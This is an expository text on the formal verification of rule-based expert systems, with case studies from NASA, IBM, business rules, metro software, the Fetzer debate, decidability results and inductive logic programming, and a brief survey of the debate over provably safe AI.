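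Waldinger and Stickel also recommend the method to people who start without a specification. These users pose a series of conjectures and gradually develop a specification by trying to prove them. Engineers can then use the specification to rebuild the system as conventional software.

Waldinger and Stickel described the systems to which they applied SNARK as simple. In his survey from the mid-1990s, Preece lists four groups that had adapted proof methods developed for other software to rule programs of this kind. Washington State University borrowed a method for concurrent programs, Honeywell adapted Dijkstra's program proofs, SRI used its theorem provers, and IBM used its "Cleanroom" method of software development. Only IBM had succeeded on an industrial scale, and the others had worked only on "toy" systems.

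### NASA's propulsive backpack

Rushby and Crow tried weak verification on the 104-rule NASA prototype. The backpack has two sides, A and B, and each has control electronics that operate its thrusters in primary or backup mode. The program compares the pilot's command with the thrusters that fire. If a side fails in primary mode, the program tests both sides in backup mode and selects one that works, or calls for help if neither does. Rushby and Crow drew this procedure as a diagram of states and arrows. They meant to prove that every rule firing follows one of the arrows, which is a transition property.

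The program spread the current state over about ten separate flags in working memory. The proof would have been fairly straightforward if the program had stored the state as a single fact. More puzzlingly, no rule contained a condition equivalent to "this side has passed its test".

The explanation was the order in which the rules fired. When the program switches to side B in backup mode, the rules that treat side B as working can fire immediately. Twelve test rules check for wrong thruster settings. If one of them fires, it records a failure and blocks the rules that treat the side as working. A side passes its test when none of the twelve fires. So the program is correct only if a matching test rule always fires before the rules that treat the side as working.

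CLIPS does not guarantee that the test rules will run before the recovery rules. The competing rules have equal priority and are enabled by the same facts, and in that case the order is unspecified, according to the documentation. The version of CLIPS that Rushby and Crow used happened to choose rules that came earlier in the program, and the test rules came earlier. To confirm this, they moved the recovery rules ahead of the test rules and simulated a side A that was faulty in both modes. The program marked side A as suspect in both orders. In the original order it then tested side A and reported it bad, but in the new order it never tested side A and declared it good.

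Their informal attempt at a proof, without a theorem prover, failed because the property is false under some of the policies that the CLIPS documentation allows. A proof could assume the accidental ordering, but it would apply to only one implementation of CLIPS, and a new release could invalidate it without any change to the rules.

Rushby and Crow also divided the possible inputs into eleven classes and ran thousands of generated test cases. The program misbehaved in four of the classes. When the pilot gave no command, it entered an infinite loop, even though it contained rules for that case. Given more than one command at once, it reported that all was well without performing any test. In the other two classes, it announced a failure of both sides before it had finished testing, although it recovered afterwards. Testing found the infinite loop, but a serious attempt at a termination proof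 should have exposed it, because no measure can decrease forever along such a loop.

Since the program carries out a fixed procedure, Rushby and Crow rewrote it in BASIC, a simple language in which the programmer writes the steps in order. About 100 lines of BASIC did the work of 97 of the rules, which took up nearly 1,500 lines of CLIPS. They left out only the seven rules that test the tanks and thrusters. They concluded that it is a "dangerous delusion" to think one can understand rule programs without considering how they execute, and recommended that NASA consider rewriting critical rule-based programs in conventional languages. They also proposed a CLIPS test mode that would put rules of equal priority in random order, which would soon have revealed this fault.

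That is a broad conclusion to draw from one prototype, which its developers built only as a demonstration. Rushby and Crow concede that the task was unusually ill-suited to rules. Their evidence is much stronger for the narrower point that a program can look like a set of independent rules, and mostly work, while its correctness depends on the rules running in an order that nobody wrote down.

### IBM's System Automation

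IBM's System Automation software starts, stops and moves applications on clusters of mainframe computers. Its users include banks, where an hour without computers can cost up to ten million dollars. The software uses a rule base to work out the status of each application, and if those rules never reach a stable result, it may stop working for the whole cluster.

The rules set variables to values instead of adding and deleting facts, but this makes little difference. Setting an application's state to "up" deletes the fact that it is down and adds the fact that it is up. Sinz, Küchlin and Lumpp (2001), in *Verification of the IBM System Automation's Expert System*, illustrate the danger with two simplified rules:

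- If the state is down, the goal is up and the dependencies are fulfilled, set the state to up.
- If the state is up and there is an input/output error, set the state to down.

Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they make the state alternate between up and down forever if the goal is up, the dependencies are fulfilled and the error persists.

Because every variable has a finite number of possible values, the system has a finite number of states, and it can run forever only by returning to a state it has already been in. The simplest case is a loop between two states that differ in one variable. Let v be the variable and let d and e be two of its values. Let D be the condition of the rule that sets v to d, and E the condition of the rule that sets v to e. The system can alternate between d and e exactly when some assignment of values makes all of these true:

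- v has the value d.
- E is true.
- D is true once v has been changed to e.

In the simplified example, d is "down" and e is "up". The three lines are all true when the goal is up, the dependencies are fulfilled and there is an error. Proving that no such loop exists means showing that no assignment of truth values makes all three lines true. This is a problem in propositional logic, and programs called SAT solvers solve such problems quickly.

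The order of evaluation matters here too, because IBM's engine evaluates some variables before others. Suppose a third rule sets the dependencies to "pending" whenever there is an error, and the engine always evaluates dependencies before state. The dependencies are then no longer fulfilled when the engine evaluates the state, so the loop cannot occur. The formula therefore needs an extra premise, that the rules for higher-priority variables have already settled. This is not weak verification, because the proof relies on part of the engine's policy, though IBM had specified that part.

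*Detection of dynamic execution errors in IBM system automation's rule-based expert system* (Sinz, Lumpp and colleagues, 2002) applied the method to the 41 rules that compute an application's overall status. That status has seven possible values, so there were 21 pairs of values and one formula to test for each pair. Each formula contained 72 yes/no propositions, and the solver took under a second on each.

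Seven of the 21 proofs failed. When a proof of this kind fails, the solver returns an assignment of values that produces the loop, and IBM's experts examined these assignments. Many combined readings that never occur together in practice, although the rules did not exclude them. Likewise, a working memory containing both valve_ok and alarm made a proof about the valve advisor fail, although no run could reach that state. Sinz and colleagues added the experts' restrictions as premises, and four of the seven failed proofs then succeeded.

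The other three were real. For one of them, the solver listed 301 assignments, too many for a person to make sense of. Sinz and colleagues used binary decision diagrams, which represent a formula compactly as a graph, to discard every variable that the two conflicting rules did not mention. That left one case, in which an application should have been available but was running in a degraded condition, and its overall status alternated between "Degraded" and "Problem".

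The team reproduced all three loops on a test mainframe. IBM then corrected the rules, and Sinz and colleagues proved that the final version contained no loop of this type. Professional testing and code review had missed the faults in a version close to shipment. Sinz and colleagues admit, however, that the faults were arguably unlikely ever to surface.

Sinz and colleagues describe their result as a restricted property of part of the rule base. The 41 rules were a small part of a rule base of a few hundred, and the proofs exclude only loops between two states. A system can also loop through three or more states. For example, it can change two variables in turn and return to its starting point after four steps. A set of rules that counts in binary on ten bits and then starts again has no loop shorter than 1,024 states, so it would pass every test for shorter loops and still never stop. Sinz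 and colleagues also worked out formulas for longer loops, confluence and a unique final result, but report no proofs of them.

The proofs also assume that outside readings stay the same while the rules run. In use, the readings can change at any moment, and each change restarts the computation, so a system without loops might never settle.

### Business rules and the order of discounts

Businesses now use rules for matters such as prices and discounts, partly because staff who are not programmers can change them. Berstel and Leconte, in *Using Constraints to Verify Properties of Rule Programs*, check such rules with a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. Unlike a SAT solver, it works directly with numbers. Their example is an online shop with three rules:

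- If a Gold customer's cart is worth $2,000 or more, add 10 points to the discount.
- If a Platinum customer's cart is worth $1,000 or more, add 15 points to the discount.
- If a Gold customer is 60 or older, make the customer Platinum.

The total discount for a Gold customer aged 60 with a cart worth $2,000 depends on which rule runs first. If the upgrade runs first, the customer receives only the Platinum discount of 15 points. If the Gold discount runs first, the customer is then upgraded and also receives the Platinum discount, for a total of 25 points.

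To find such cases, Berstel and Leconte list the sequences in which the rules can fire and translate each sequence into equations that relate the values before and after it. For each pair of sequences, the solver looks for a starting state that permits both and leads to different results. If it finds one, the rules are not confluent, and the user receives the customer's details as an example. Similarly, to check the safety property that no Platinum customer is ever downgraded, the solver looks for a sequence that starts with a Platinum customer and ends with a Gold or Silver one.

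In practice an engine gives the same discount every time, because it chooses between equally ranked rules by a fixed criterion, such as their names. Renaming a rule could therefore change what a customer pays. This is the NASA fault in a commercial setting, where the usual remedy is to assign explicit priorities.

Berstel and Leconte consider only programs that stop, which they can ensure by letting each rule fire at most once, and they have no general way to list the sequences under every policy. The solver can also be extremely slow. Given the conditions x < y and y < x, a simple solver removes one possible value at a time, and a 32-bit variable has more than four billion values. Their solver recognises some of these cases and otherwise stops after a set number of steps without declaring the conditions impossible. The tool is therefore better at finding errors than at proving their absence.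 Correct programs are the hardest case because the solver has to eliminate every possibility.

### From rule programs to proof tools

CLIPS is still in use. *Making Robots Play by the Rules* (2025) describes software that connects it to ROS 2, a widely used framework for programming robots. The action part of a CLIPS rule is a small program that can change the stored facts, so the list of applicable rules keeps changing during a run. All the questions Rushby and Crow raised about firing order therefore apply to robots controlled this way.

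An engineer can verify such programs with general tools instead of building a special one. Brezovan and Badica (2018), in *Using the Event-B Formal Method and the Rodin Framework*, use Event-B, a language for describing systems that change over time. An Event-B model consists of variables, invariants and events. Each event has a condition and an action, as a rule does, so rules translate naturally into events. Its software, Rodin, generates proof obligations stating that each event preserves each invariant, and helps the user prove them. Brezovan and Badica use this method to check the consistency of forward-chaining rule bases, and demonstrate it on an example written in CLIPS.

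Model checkers offer more automation. They explore the reachable states of a finite model and report any run that violates a stated property. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) presents a translator from Soar, a rule language for building intelligent agents, to the model checker nuXmv, and applies it to an agent for urban air transport. The translator turns each rule's conditions into the conditions of a possible transition, and its actions into new values for the variables. It also generates a module that reproduces Soar's cycle of selecting a proposed rule and then applying it, so the model includes the engine's operation as well as the rules.

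Translation is still much of the work. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) covers three small models of human thinking written in Soar and a similar system, ACT-R. One represents a hungry and thirsty agent, and another solves a puzzle about measuring water with jugs. The researchers translated all three into nuXmv's language by hand and used the translations to study how the models behave, but did not run the model checker on them. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an automatic search of the reachable states for rules about ethical decisions under risk. Its example is also small, with six rules that become twelve after the method splits them into a simpler form.

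Proofs about rules can also contain mistakes, even when specialists write them. *The Chase in Lean* (2026) concerns rules that can introduce new individuals, such as "every person has a parent". Applying that rule to one person creates a parent, who also needs a parent, and so on, so whether the process terminates is a constant concern. Some published claims about termination contain subtle but crucial errors. A 2018 publication greatly underestimated how hard it is to decide one form of termination, and a 2017 publication proposed a test for non-termination that did not guarantee it. In response, *The Chase in Lean* provides a library of definitions and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

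For a simpler rule language, Datalog, researchers have verified entire engines with the proof assistant Rocq. Datalog rules cannot introduce new individuals, so the number of facts they can produce is finite, and a run that only adds facts must stop. Verifying the fastest modern engines in full is still extremely difficult. Instead, an engine can write out a certificate for each result, which a much smaller verified program then checks. This gives assurance about each result that passes, without a proof that the engine will always be right.

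## Where a proof about a rule base stops

One invariant of the valve advisor is that it never recommends open_valve unless high_pressure is in working memory. Suppose a company installs the advisor beside a real tank, and its engineers want to conclude that the system will never advise an operator to open the valve at normal pressure. The theorem alone does not support that conclusion. The engineers also need these premises:

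1. The inference engine runs the rules as the logic describes.
2. The formal rules and requirements mean what the people or documents behind them meant.
3. The specification covers what matters.
4. The inputs and the surroundings match the model.
5. Someone can settle the question by proof, at an acceptable cost.

Without the last of these there is no theorem to start from. The others can each fail while the theorem remains perfectly correct.

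### Whether the engine follows the logic

Programs that check rule bases for anomalies usually assume a particular kind of engine. Preece explains that KB-Reducer gives meaningful results only if the engine never withdraws a conclusion, fires any rule whose conditions hold, and has all the available inputs before it starts. The NASA backpack program did not meet these requirements, since its correctness depended on which rule the engine chose first.

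An inference engine built on logic can still draw conclusions that do not follow from its facts and rules. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, gives the example of Prolog, which matches a question to a fact or rule by finding values for the variables that make the two identical. A variable should not match a larger expression that contains it, and the test for this is called the occurs check. Prolog interpreters omitted the check to save time, which made them unsound.

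Suppose a Prolog program contains one fact, that every number x is smaller than the successor of x. A user asks whether some number y is smaller than itself. To match the question to the fact, Prolog sets x equal to y and then has to set y equal to the successor of y. The occurs check rejects this match, so the answer is no. Without the check, Prolog accepts the match and answers yes, although this does not follow from the fact.

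One remedy is to verify the engine. Another is to check a certificate for each result, as researchers have done for Datalog. For a conclusion the engine has reached, the certificate can list the rule firings that led to it. Certifying that a conclusion does not follow takes more work, and it matters whenever a rule has a "not" condition. For rules that only add facts, the checker can confirm that the final set of facts contains the inputs and that no rule would add anything more. The set then contains every derivable fact, so any fact missing from it does not follow.

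The railway industry has relied on expert review instead. Many driverless metros run software developed with the B method, in which engineers prove a program against its specification as they write it. The method's tool, Atelier B, has a theorem prover that is itself an inference engine with a database of rules. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) reports that the prover obtained its railway certification through expert review of the engine and a core set of rules.

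Users can add their own rules to the prover's database, and a false rule could let the prover accept a false statement as proved. Engineers added 3,000 mathematical rules for a typical automatic train pilot, and software proved 85 per cent of them automatically. An engineer had to write a proof of each of the other 450 or so in ordinary language for a third party to check. A machine-generated proof about such a system may therefore depend on a few hundred arguments that only people have checked.

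The results have still been good. The software for line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998, came from more than 110,000 lines of B. Lecomte and colleagues, whose company develops Atelier B, write that nobody found a bug in it after the proof was complete, in testing or in service. This is strong evidence that the whole process worked, including the people who ran it, but weaker evidence that the prover has no errors.

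The engine also depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor. seL4, the core of an operating system, is one of the best-known verified programs. In *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, Paulson (2025) quotes its developers' published assumptions, which include the assembly code, the boot code and the hardware. A second article, *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), mentions a test of C compilers that found bugs only in the unverified parts of CompCert, a verified compiler. Paulson takes this as evidence that verified code does not turn out to have bugs.

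Engineers can reduce some of the remaining risk without a proof. Lecomte and colleagues describe a hardware platform that translates one B program into machine code by two different routes. Two small processors each run both versions, and the platform compares the four results. If one differs, the faulty processor restarts. The platform also reads back its own outputs and shuts down if its commands have no effect. Its designers need to assume only that the compilers and processors do not all fail in the same way at once, rather than that they never fail.

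### From the written document to the formula

Most rules start as prose in a manual, a regulation or an expert's explanation, and someone has to translate them into a formal language. The logician Barwise noted in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) that errors often enter when people turn an English description into a formal specification, so he recommended first describing an algorithm in the clear, semi-formal English that mathematicians use.

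Suppose the tank's manual reads, "Do not open the relief valve unless the pressure is high." The correct translation is open_valve → high_pressure. A careless translator might write high_pressure → open_valve, which would require the valve to open whenever the pressure is high. A theorem prover will accept either formula as a requirement. The valve advisor satisfies the first but violates the second, because it sounds the alarm instead of opening the valve when the pressure is high and the valve is broken. The failed proof might alert someone to the mistake, but there would be no such warning if the rules happened to satisfy the mistranslation.

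One way to look for mistranslations is to have two people or programs translate the sentence separately, then use a solver to search for a situation in which their formulas disagree. Here the solver could return an open valve at normal pressure, which only the second formula allows. The manual's author can judge that case without reading any logic. But if both translators misread the sentence in the same way, the solver will find no disagreement.

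Language models can now do much of the translation into formulas, but someone still has to check what the formulas mean, as with the Prolog programs in *GOFAI meets Generative AI*. As translation gets easier, there are more formulas to read, so checking them gets harder.

Metro builders have developed a careful routine for translating written rules into formal ones. Their software depends on large tables of data about the track, which people used to check by hand. According to Lecomte and colleagues, checking 100,000 items against 1,000 rules usually took more than six months, and the data kept changing in the meantime. From 2003, engineers translated the rules into the language of B so that a program could check the data. The check now takes minutes, not counting the time to write the formal rules.

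The rules come from international standards, national regulations, and the practices of operators and manufacturers. Most fit on a page once formalised, but some take ten, partly because the original text leaves so much implicit. Independent engineers then read each rule and test it on data containing every kind of error it is supposed to catch.

These tests can expose a rule that checks nothing, a fault that is otherwise easy to miss. Each rule selects some items and states what must be true of them. For example, one rule selects every signal in the territory of an interlocking (the equipment that keeps two trains off the same section of track) and requires each one to be on the interlocking's list. If the translator gets the selection wrong so that it matches no signals, the rule will pass any data. Testing it with a signal missing from the list reveals the fault, because the rule passes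 when it should fail.

### What to put in the specification

Rushby observed that AI software generally had no specification. Users therefore did not know what the correct output would be, and failures could go unnoticed. A wrong diagnosis might become apparent only at an autopsy, or when mechanics took an engine apart.

Rushby proposed separating the requirements that engineers can specify exactly from those they cannot. Engineers can state service requirements, such as input and output formats, processing speed and the explanations the system must provide, as precisely as they would for any other program. Competency requirements concern knowledge and skill, and they may have to remain vague, for example "diagnose faults in this machine as well as the factory's experts do".

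Competency requirements specify either how well a system should perform (desired competency) or how badly it may perform (minimum competency). A system developed at SRI planned how to load an army division's tanks, helicopters and other equipment onto transport aircraft. Its users wanted a nearly optimal plan, but an optimal plan is hard to define and even harder to recognise. The minimum competency was much easier to state. The aircraft must stay balanced within fixed limits while the crew moves heavy equipment in flight and drops it by parachute. A separate program can check any plan against this requirement by calculating the centre of gravity at each stage.

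The balance requirement is easy to state because it depends only on the plan and the physics of the aircraft, but a requirement to do what an expert would do depends on experts agreeing, and they often do not. Rushby recounts the history of R1, which worked out how to assemble the components of VAX computers. After five rounds of tests on ten orders each, its evaluators judged it expert enough for routine use. A year later, a human expert was changing 40 to 50 per cent of its configurations. Many of the test orders had been trivial, and the evaluators had disagreed about the right way to do the job.

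An expert panel evaluated a mixed set of recommendations from MYCIN and nine people, who ranged from students to faculty members. The panel approved 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations and no more than 62.5 per cent of any person's. Neither MYCIN nor any of the nine people would have met a specification that required the panel's approval in every case.

Experts can also be a poor standard even when they agree. In one experiment that Rushby cites, expert judges predicted students' grades at the University of Oregon. The average validity of their predictions (how closely they tracked the actual grades) was 0.37, while a formula that weighted every piece of information equally scored 0.60. A system proved to reproduce the judges' predictions would therefore be less accurate than that formula.

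Engineers can test desired competency without experts if they have an accurate model of the subject. For an electrical circuit, they can introduce a fault into a mathematical model, calculate the symptoms, give these to the expert system, and see whether it finds the fault. The model may be too slow to use for diagnosis, which would require trying combinations of faults one by one until the symptoms matched, but it is fast enough for testing.

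Minimum requirements are the natural things to prove first, but prohibitions alone are too weak, because a planner that loads nothing would satisfy a ban on unbalanced aircraft. The engineers of the valve advisor would also want to prove that it recommends opening the valve when the pressure is high, the valve works and no sensor has failed, since nobody disputes the right action in that case.

Even after a complete proof, developers still need to test the specification itself. Gerwin Klein, who works on seL4, told Paulson that the team still tests verified code to confirm that its interface does what they intended. They also test its speed and other timing properties.

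### Sensors, surroundings and users

The valve advisor's invariant connects open_valve with the fact high_pressure in working memory, which is only a record. A further premise has to connect that record with the actual pressure in the tank. If the pressure sensor sticks at a high reading, the advisor may recommend opening the valve at normal pressure, even though the invariant still holds.

Barwise calls a program correct if it carries out the intended algorithm, and a computer system correct if it does the intended job in the real world. Proving that a system is correct would require a model of its surroundings and its users. Barwise argues that many bugs in released programs come from situations or uses that the designers failed to anticipate. Users are especially hard to model because the outcome depends on what they believe about the program, what they want, and whether they can operate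 it quickly and accurately. For example, an operator who takes "hold" to mean "hold the valve open" could make the valve advisor fail at its job even if its rules had no faults.

Even a flawless proof about the NASA prototype's rules would have applied only to the propulsive backpack those rules described. Rushby and Crow list how it differed from the real one. The prototype assumed that at most one component would fail at a time. It left out the isolation valves and reduced complex control signals to simple on/off values. It also assumed that the two sides shared information about their status, which they apparently did not. A pilot wearing the real backpack had to start by shutting off one side at random, whereas the program could go straight to the faulty side.

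Assumptions about inputs can also enter during the proof. Some of IBM's proofs about its mainframe software succeeded only after the company's experts ruled out combinations of readings that do not occur in practice. Each exclusion is a claim about the equipment, and replacing a sensor could make it false. A program can at least check for the excluded combinations while it runs and warn its operators that the proof no longer applies.

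### Fetzer's objection

If every theorem needs such premises, perhaps no proof can establish anything about a working computer. Computer scientists argued bitterly over this question in 1988 and 1989. C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of program verification, had called programming an exact science because one could, in principle, work out everything a program would do in any given environment from its text by deduction alone. The philosopher James Fetzer attacked this idea in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that a proof can apply to an algorithm because an algorithm is a logical structure. But a program running on a machine is part of a physical process, and people can learn about physical processes only from experience, which does not give certainty. Fetzer concluded that, even in theory, no method can guarantee what programs will do with complete reliability.

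Ten researchers, including David Gries and Nancy Leveson, responded with a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They accused Fetzer of attacking a claim the field did not make, that it could guarantee absolutely how a program would run on hardware. They also pointed to successful work on compilers, operating systems and hardware.

In a printed reply, Fetzer cited Hoare as someone who had made the claim. He also distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract things, from relative verification, which applies to machines but is never conclusive. He denied having called verification useless and said the danger was in pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee performance.

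The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests, and Barwise gives the clearest account of the disagreement that remained. A theorem is about a mathematical model of a computer. It applies to the real computer as far as the model fits, which is a matter of evidence. The same is true of all applied mathematics, and computers are one of the easier cases because people design them and understand fairly well how they work.

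Hoare's phrase "in any given environment" shows how easily people confuse the model with the machine. Barwise had left the phrase out when quoting Hoare, and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to object. Barwise answered that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings of a computer or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer was right that proof is impossible under the first meaning, but under the second it is possible, and its usefulness depends on how well the description fits the surroundings.

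Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a much shorter refutation. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a statement that is always true, any program satisfies it, including one running on a physical machine, and the proof takes a single step. This refutes the literal claim that program verification is impossible. But such a specification requires nothing, so the proof gives no assurance about the tank. If a specification does require something of the physical machine, the proof needs assumptions about how that machine behaves.

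Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who believes that verification makes testing unnecessary. A short test drive lets a driver make a good guess at how a car will handle a steep hill. Software is less predictable, since a program that runs well might still fail disastrously under one very specific, seemingly irrelevant condition. Engineers who want confidence in an installed system need both testing and proof, because a test examines the real machine on only a few inputs, while a proof covers every input but only in a model.

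Proof checkers now examine every step of the proofs that verification produces, which weakens an older objection. In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read and discuss its proof, and that nobody would do this for such long and tedious proofs. The objection now applies mainly to the specification, which people still have to read.

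### Which questions an algorithm can settle

A question is decidable if some algorithm always ends with the right answer. Entailment is decidable for rules without variables, but Church and Turing showed that it is not decidable in general for rules with variables. It remains decidable when such rules refer only to a fixed list of individuals, because one can replace each rule with all its instances. There may be too many instances to process, though. A rule with three variables, applied to 1,000 individuals, has a billion instances.

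Termination becomes undecidable once rules can store unlimited data, such as whole numbers of any size. These rules can imitate any computer program. One fact records the current line, other facts record the values of the variables, and each line of the program has its own rule. The rule system stops exactly when the program does. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it stops, so none can do this for every rule system.

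Adding two rules extends the result to confluence. Suppose the imitated program runs in a fixed order. Both new rules apply only when the program has stopped and there is no answer yet. One adds the answer "yes" and the other adds "no". If the program stops, the final result depends on which rule fires first, so the system is not confluent. If the program never stops, there is only one possible run, so the system is confluent. An algorithm that could always decide confluence could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

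These results do not rule out a proof for a particular rule base, and a designer can avoid them altogether by restricting the rule language. Dhungana, Tang and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Verification of Interactive Rule-Based Configuration Systems (Additional Material)*, did this for DOPLER, a system in use at Siemens for configuring products. In their example, a customer chooses options for a steel plant, and after each choice the rules fill in or change other settings. Four of the rules, slightly simplified, are:

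- If the gap checker is included, set the caster type to "slab".
- If the caster type is "slab", remove the gap checker.
- If there is no gap checker, include the taper unit.
- If the taper unit is included, include the gap checker.

These rules can keep removing and restoring the gap checker forever. To find such loops, Dhungana and colleagues defined a logic with a fixed list of yes/no propositions. A setting with a few possible values, such as the caster type, needs only a few propositions. Each proposition is true, false or not yet settled, so n propositions allow at most 3^n states, or 729 for the six propositions of the valve advisor. Because that number is finite, an algorithm can decide whether the rules are consistent, whether they can loop and whether they are confluent. Dhungana and colleagues say their procedure takes a lot of computation but is effective, and report that it found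 errors in existing models.

The designers of the B method instead chose a language expressive enough to describe a train's braking curve. That language is undecidable, so people have to complete the proofs that the prover cannot. For the automatic train pilot, the tool generated 23,000 statements to prove, proved 83 per cent of them automatically, and left about 3,900 for engineers to prove interactively. Lecomte and colleagues call this interactive work the most time-consuming part of a formal development.

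When the prover fails to prove a statement, the statement may be true but too hard for it, the rule database may lack a rule that the proof needs, or the engineer may have made a mistake in the program that makes the statement false. The prover gives the same result in all three cases, so engineers look for mistakes, often just by reading the unproved statements, before they spend time trying to prove them.

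### The dispute over provably safe AI

The argument about models and machines has returned in a dispute over whether anyone can prove that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches, including one that Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023. These approaches use a safety specification, a world model and a verifier, and aim to give quantitative guarantees about an AI system's behaviour. The specification has to cover what matters, the world model has to match the system's surroundings, and the verifier has to be sound and fast enough to use. An expert system needs the same things, but the surroundings of the AI systems in this dispute may include much of the world.

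In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects to the world model. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* about proofs that involve biology, which might require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Nora Ammann, who defends the programme in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls these the two most substantive critiques.

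A quantitative guarantee partly answers the objection, because one can use an imprecise model to show that the probability of harm is below some figure, provided that one knows how imprecise the model is. Finding that out requires observation, and the degree of imprecision varies greatly by subject. Engineers can calculate an aircraft's centre of gravity very accurately, but nobody can calculate with comparable confidence what an unfamiliar molecule will do in the human body. The critics' case is therefore strong against guarantees that depend on biology, and much weaker against a limited requirement like the one for the loading planner.

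The two sides are closer on software. Tegmark now advocates "vericoding", using neural networks to write formally verified code instead of deploying the networks directly. In *Provably Safe AI* (November 2025), Tegmark reported that AI systems succeeded in 82 per cent of attempts in the verification language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. The success rate on a related task, automatic verification, had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because verified tools could not compete with generally capable AI.

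Tegmark's figures are probably already out of date. AI systems now prove open problems in research mathematics and write the proofs in a form that a computer can check, so proving things about programs and rule bases takes much less work. No one needs to trust the AI that found a proof, because a small checker can confirm it. Tegmark says the verification process takes just 300 lines of Python, which a careful person can read.

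Making proofs easier to produce will not correct a mistranslated rule, a missing requirement or a faulty sensor. Tegmark's group is working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal. A proof about its code could rule out whole classes of programming error. But Paulson notes that nearly all proofs about cryptographic protocols treat the underlying encryption as perfect. If a proof about Signal does the same, the app's users will still depend on the strength of the encryption and the security of their phones.

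## What can be proved about learned rules without trusting the examples

A theorem prover works from the text of the rules, so it can check learned rules the same way it checks rules written by a person. Learned rules are also supposed to fit the examples, and some learners guarantee that they do. The value of that guarantee depends on how accurate the examples are, but a proof that the rules meet a written requirement holds even if every example is wrong.

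### Learning rules in logical form

In inductive logic programming, the learner starts with background knowledge, B, which consists of facts and rules it may rely on. It also receives positive examples, which are facts that the learned rules should make derivable, and negative examples, which are facts that should stay underivable. Its output is a set of rules, H. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, define the task by four conditions, in which each negative example appears as a negated fact:

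- B and the negative examples do not contradict each other.
- B alone does not entail the positive examples. Otherwise there would be nothing to learn.
- B and H together entail all the positive examples.
- B, H and the negative examples do not contradict one another.

Their main illustration concerns a family. B contains the rule that X is the grandfather of Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. It also contains the facts that Henry is Jane's father and that Jane is the mother of John and Alice, but no rule defining a parent. The positive examples are that Henry is the grandfather of John and of Alice. The negative examples are that John is not Henry's grandfather and that Alice is not John's grandfather.

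A learner can reach a suitable rule by asking what is missing from a proof of the first positive example:

1. For Henry to be John's grandfather, Henry must be the father of some Z who is John's parent.
2. Henry is Jane's father, so it would be enough if Jane were John's parent.
3. The only fact in B that connects Jane with John is that she is his mother.
4. Replacing the names with variables gives the rule "if X is the mother of Y, then X is a parent of Y".

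The new rule also explains the example about Alice, and it meets all four conditions. So does the absurd rule "everyone is a parent of everyone". It makes Jane a parent of John and Alice, as required, and it does not contradict the negative examples, because under B neither John nor Alice has any children. But it also makes Jane a parent of Henry, which implies that Henry is his own grandfather.

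Muggleton and De Raedt stress that an induced rule is not guaranteed to be true, since it does not follow from what the learner was given. They add that the evidence can include general statements, such as "nobody is their own grandfather", which would exclude the absurd rule. A learner given such a statement has part of a specification as well as examples.

In most applications the user supplies only positive examples, and the learner obtains the negative ones from the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact missing from the database as false. If a database lists Oliver as a bird but has no entry about whether Oliver flies, the learner rejects the rule "every bird flies", although nobody has observed a bird that can't fly.

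### What a complete learner guarantees

A learner's hypothesis space is the set of rule sets it can output. Cropper and Dumančić (2022) explain in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* that this space is infinite unless it is restricted, so the user limits, for example, which relations a rule may mention and how many variables it may contain. Even then, the space is usually far too large to test one rule set at a time.

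Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, describe a learner called Popper, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses. The program generates a rule set, tests it on the examples, and uses each failure to discard many other rule sets untested. In one example, the task is to learn what the last letter of a word is. The positive examples are that "laura" ends in a and "penelope" ends in e. The negative examples are that "emma" does not end in m and "james" does not end in e. The run goes as follows:

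1. Popper tries "the last letter is the first letter". This gives l and p, so it entails neither positive example. Popper discards it, along with every version that adds further conditions, because those entail even less.
2. Popper tries "the last letter is the second letter". This gives the right answer for both positive examples, but it also gives m for "emma". Popper discards it, along with every rule set that contains it, because those entail at least as much.
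3. Popper tries "the last letter is the first letter of the reversed word". This agrees with all four examples, so Popper returns it.

Cropper and Morel call a rule set a solution if, together with the background knowledge B, it entails every positive example and no negative one. They prove that Popper returns only solutions, that it returns one if the hypothesis space contains any, and that no solution is shorter than the one it returns. The first proof is short because Popper tests every rule set before returning it. The other two depend on showing that Popper never discards a shortest solution. All three results assume that every program in the hypothesis space terminates. In practice, Popper stops any test that takes too long.

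These guarantees are useful. For example, if Popper searches the whole space and returns nothing, no rule set in the space fits the examples, so the user needs a larger space or better data. But the guarantees concern only the examples and the hypothesis space. If the user had left out the example about "emma", Popper could have stopped at step 2, because the second-letter rule gives "a" for "james", which is consistent with the remaining negative example. The wrong rule would have been a solution, and it is exactly as long as the right one, so all three theorems would still have held.

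### Proving a requirement of the finished rules

Once rules have been learned, one can check whether they satisfy a requirement s without using the examples. As with written rules, one adds the negation of s to the rules and searches for a contradiction, using resolution or a SAT solver. If the rules compare numbers, one can use an SMT solver, which combines the methods of a SAT solver with procedures for arithmetic.

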